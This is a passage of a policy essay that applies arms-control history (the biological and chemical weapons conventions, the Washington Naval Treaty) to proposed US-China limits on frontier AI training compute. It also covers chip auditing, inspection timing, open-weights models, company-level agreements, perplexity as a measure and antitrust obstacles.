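The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and companies' secrets. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits.

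Vaynman and Volpe's two variables don't fully explain the difference. They code chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same way, as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, narrowly used by militaries and widely used by civilians. Yet they put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons outside it. Quantity probably explains part of the difference. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent takes tonnes of chemicals and a plant to make them, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from one small vial. The companies' interests also differed. The chemical industry feared exclusion from trade, while the drug industry mostly feared losing secrets.

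Training a frontier AI model is like making chemical weapons in that it takes a huge, visible plant and specialised supplies. The finished model is more like a germ, because it is a file that someone can copy and run on far less equipment. An agreement on training is therefore much more likely to work than an agreement on possession.

### How would a US-China limit reach one company?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobwould train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. This invented limit is ten times the level that Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes as a standard threshold for extra government scrutiny. The agreement would avoid one of Vaynman and Volpe's problems, because inspectors wouldn't have to tell military from civilian training if the limit applied to both. But both countries would give up the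 civilian benefits of larger models.

Anthropic wouldn't be a party to the agreement, so the US government would have to bind it through American law. If the president signed a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it, and Congress would probably need to pass a statute before officials could punish a company for breaking the limit. A president who relied on emergency powers instead could lose in court, as Truman did after he seized the steel mills.

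The statute could then follow the steps Belfield proposes. Anthropic would notify a regulator before a large training run and submit a risk assessment. Since it rents most of its computers, Amazon and Google would also have to report how their data centres were being used. An auditor could send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered too slowly might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing about the work itself. This would partly solve the disclosure problem.

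Chinese officials would want more than an American regulator's word that American companies were complying with an agreement. An international body could send inspectors with American escorts, as happens at chemical plants, though the government might need a warrant if an owner refused entry. Chinese officials could get DeepSeek to comply much faster, but Americans would have more trouble checking that it had, since few people in China could safely expose a violation.

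The inspectors would also have to be quick. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1,475,000 such chips, would need this long to reach the limit:

10²⁷ ÷ (1,475,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or about 20 days

A monthly inspection could miss the whole run. But a secret cluster of 15,000 chips would need more than five years, so inspectors could safely ignore small sites for now. Belfield adds that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the AI chip supply chain, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 makers. Governments could therefore count chips as they leave the factory.

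The limit would weaken as developers found ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. It would also miss improvements that come after training. Since 2024, developers have made models better at hard problems by letting them reason for longer before they answer, which uses computing power each time the model runs.

Chesterman doubts that states will build ambitious institutions before something goes badly wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, was created after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to their use in the First World War. He names an exception, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It required governments to restrict what private companies made, as they would have to with AI.

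### What would open weights escape?

A limit on training would cover future open weights models as well as closed ones, because training either kind needs a large data centre, but it would not cover models that people had already downloaded. Anyone with a copy could remove its safeguards or train it further on a small cluster, using far fewer operations than the limit allowed. The two governments could forbid new releases, but a company in a third country might publish its own model unless that country joined them.

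Sabotage also does little against published models, since a state that destroyed DeepSeek's data centre would leave thousands of copies untouched. But a published model is of little use in a bid for dominance, because rivals can run it too, and they can test what it can do instead of guessing. Closed projects are the most likely to alarm another state, and their developers have data centres that other states could inspect or sabotage.

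### Can companies agree on limits themselves?

Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry identifying marks or run on special hardware. They expect companies to join to gain access to government customers, get help with compliance and avoid being shut out of markets. The scheme would move AI out of the dead zone by making military systems recognisable, but a state planning to cheat would leave off the marks. Vaynman and Volpe accept that it could work only if a secret lead would be short and the advantage from cheating small, the opposite of what believers in superintelligence expect.

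Developers could also set a limit without any state's involvement. For example, they might agree on how far AI may surpass human ability, and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough.

Such an agreement would need a measure of progress. One candidate is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. That is about the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely words.

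A developer can calculate perplexity during training, months before it has finished refining and testing the model, and can share the number without revealing how the model works. But perplexity doesn't reflect much of what makes a model capable, and a developer could make a model look weaker by testing it on unusual text. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text.

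Naval arms control ran into the same difficulty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships but allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons each. The naval powers responded by building many cruisers of almost exactly that size. AI developers would probably design around any single measure in a similar way, so a serious agreement would need several measures, including direct tests of dangerous abilities, and outsiders to check the results.

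American antitrust law is another obstacle to arms control agreements between AI companies. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products could easily count as one. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts would probably be more tolerant of shared safety tests that left each company free to decide when to release its models.

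Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. AI developers could likewise use a safety agreement to save money or shut out a new competitor, and outsiders would have trouble telling such an agreement from a sincere one.

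Congress could exempt an agreement on AI limits from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials have to supervise such agreements, so a limit that began among companies would end up partly under state control. American officials would have no authority over DeepSeek, and the American developers would have to decide how long to respect a limit that a Chinese competitor had exceeded.
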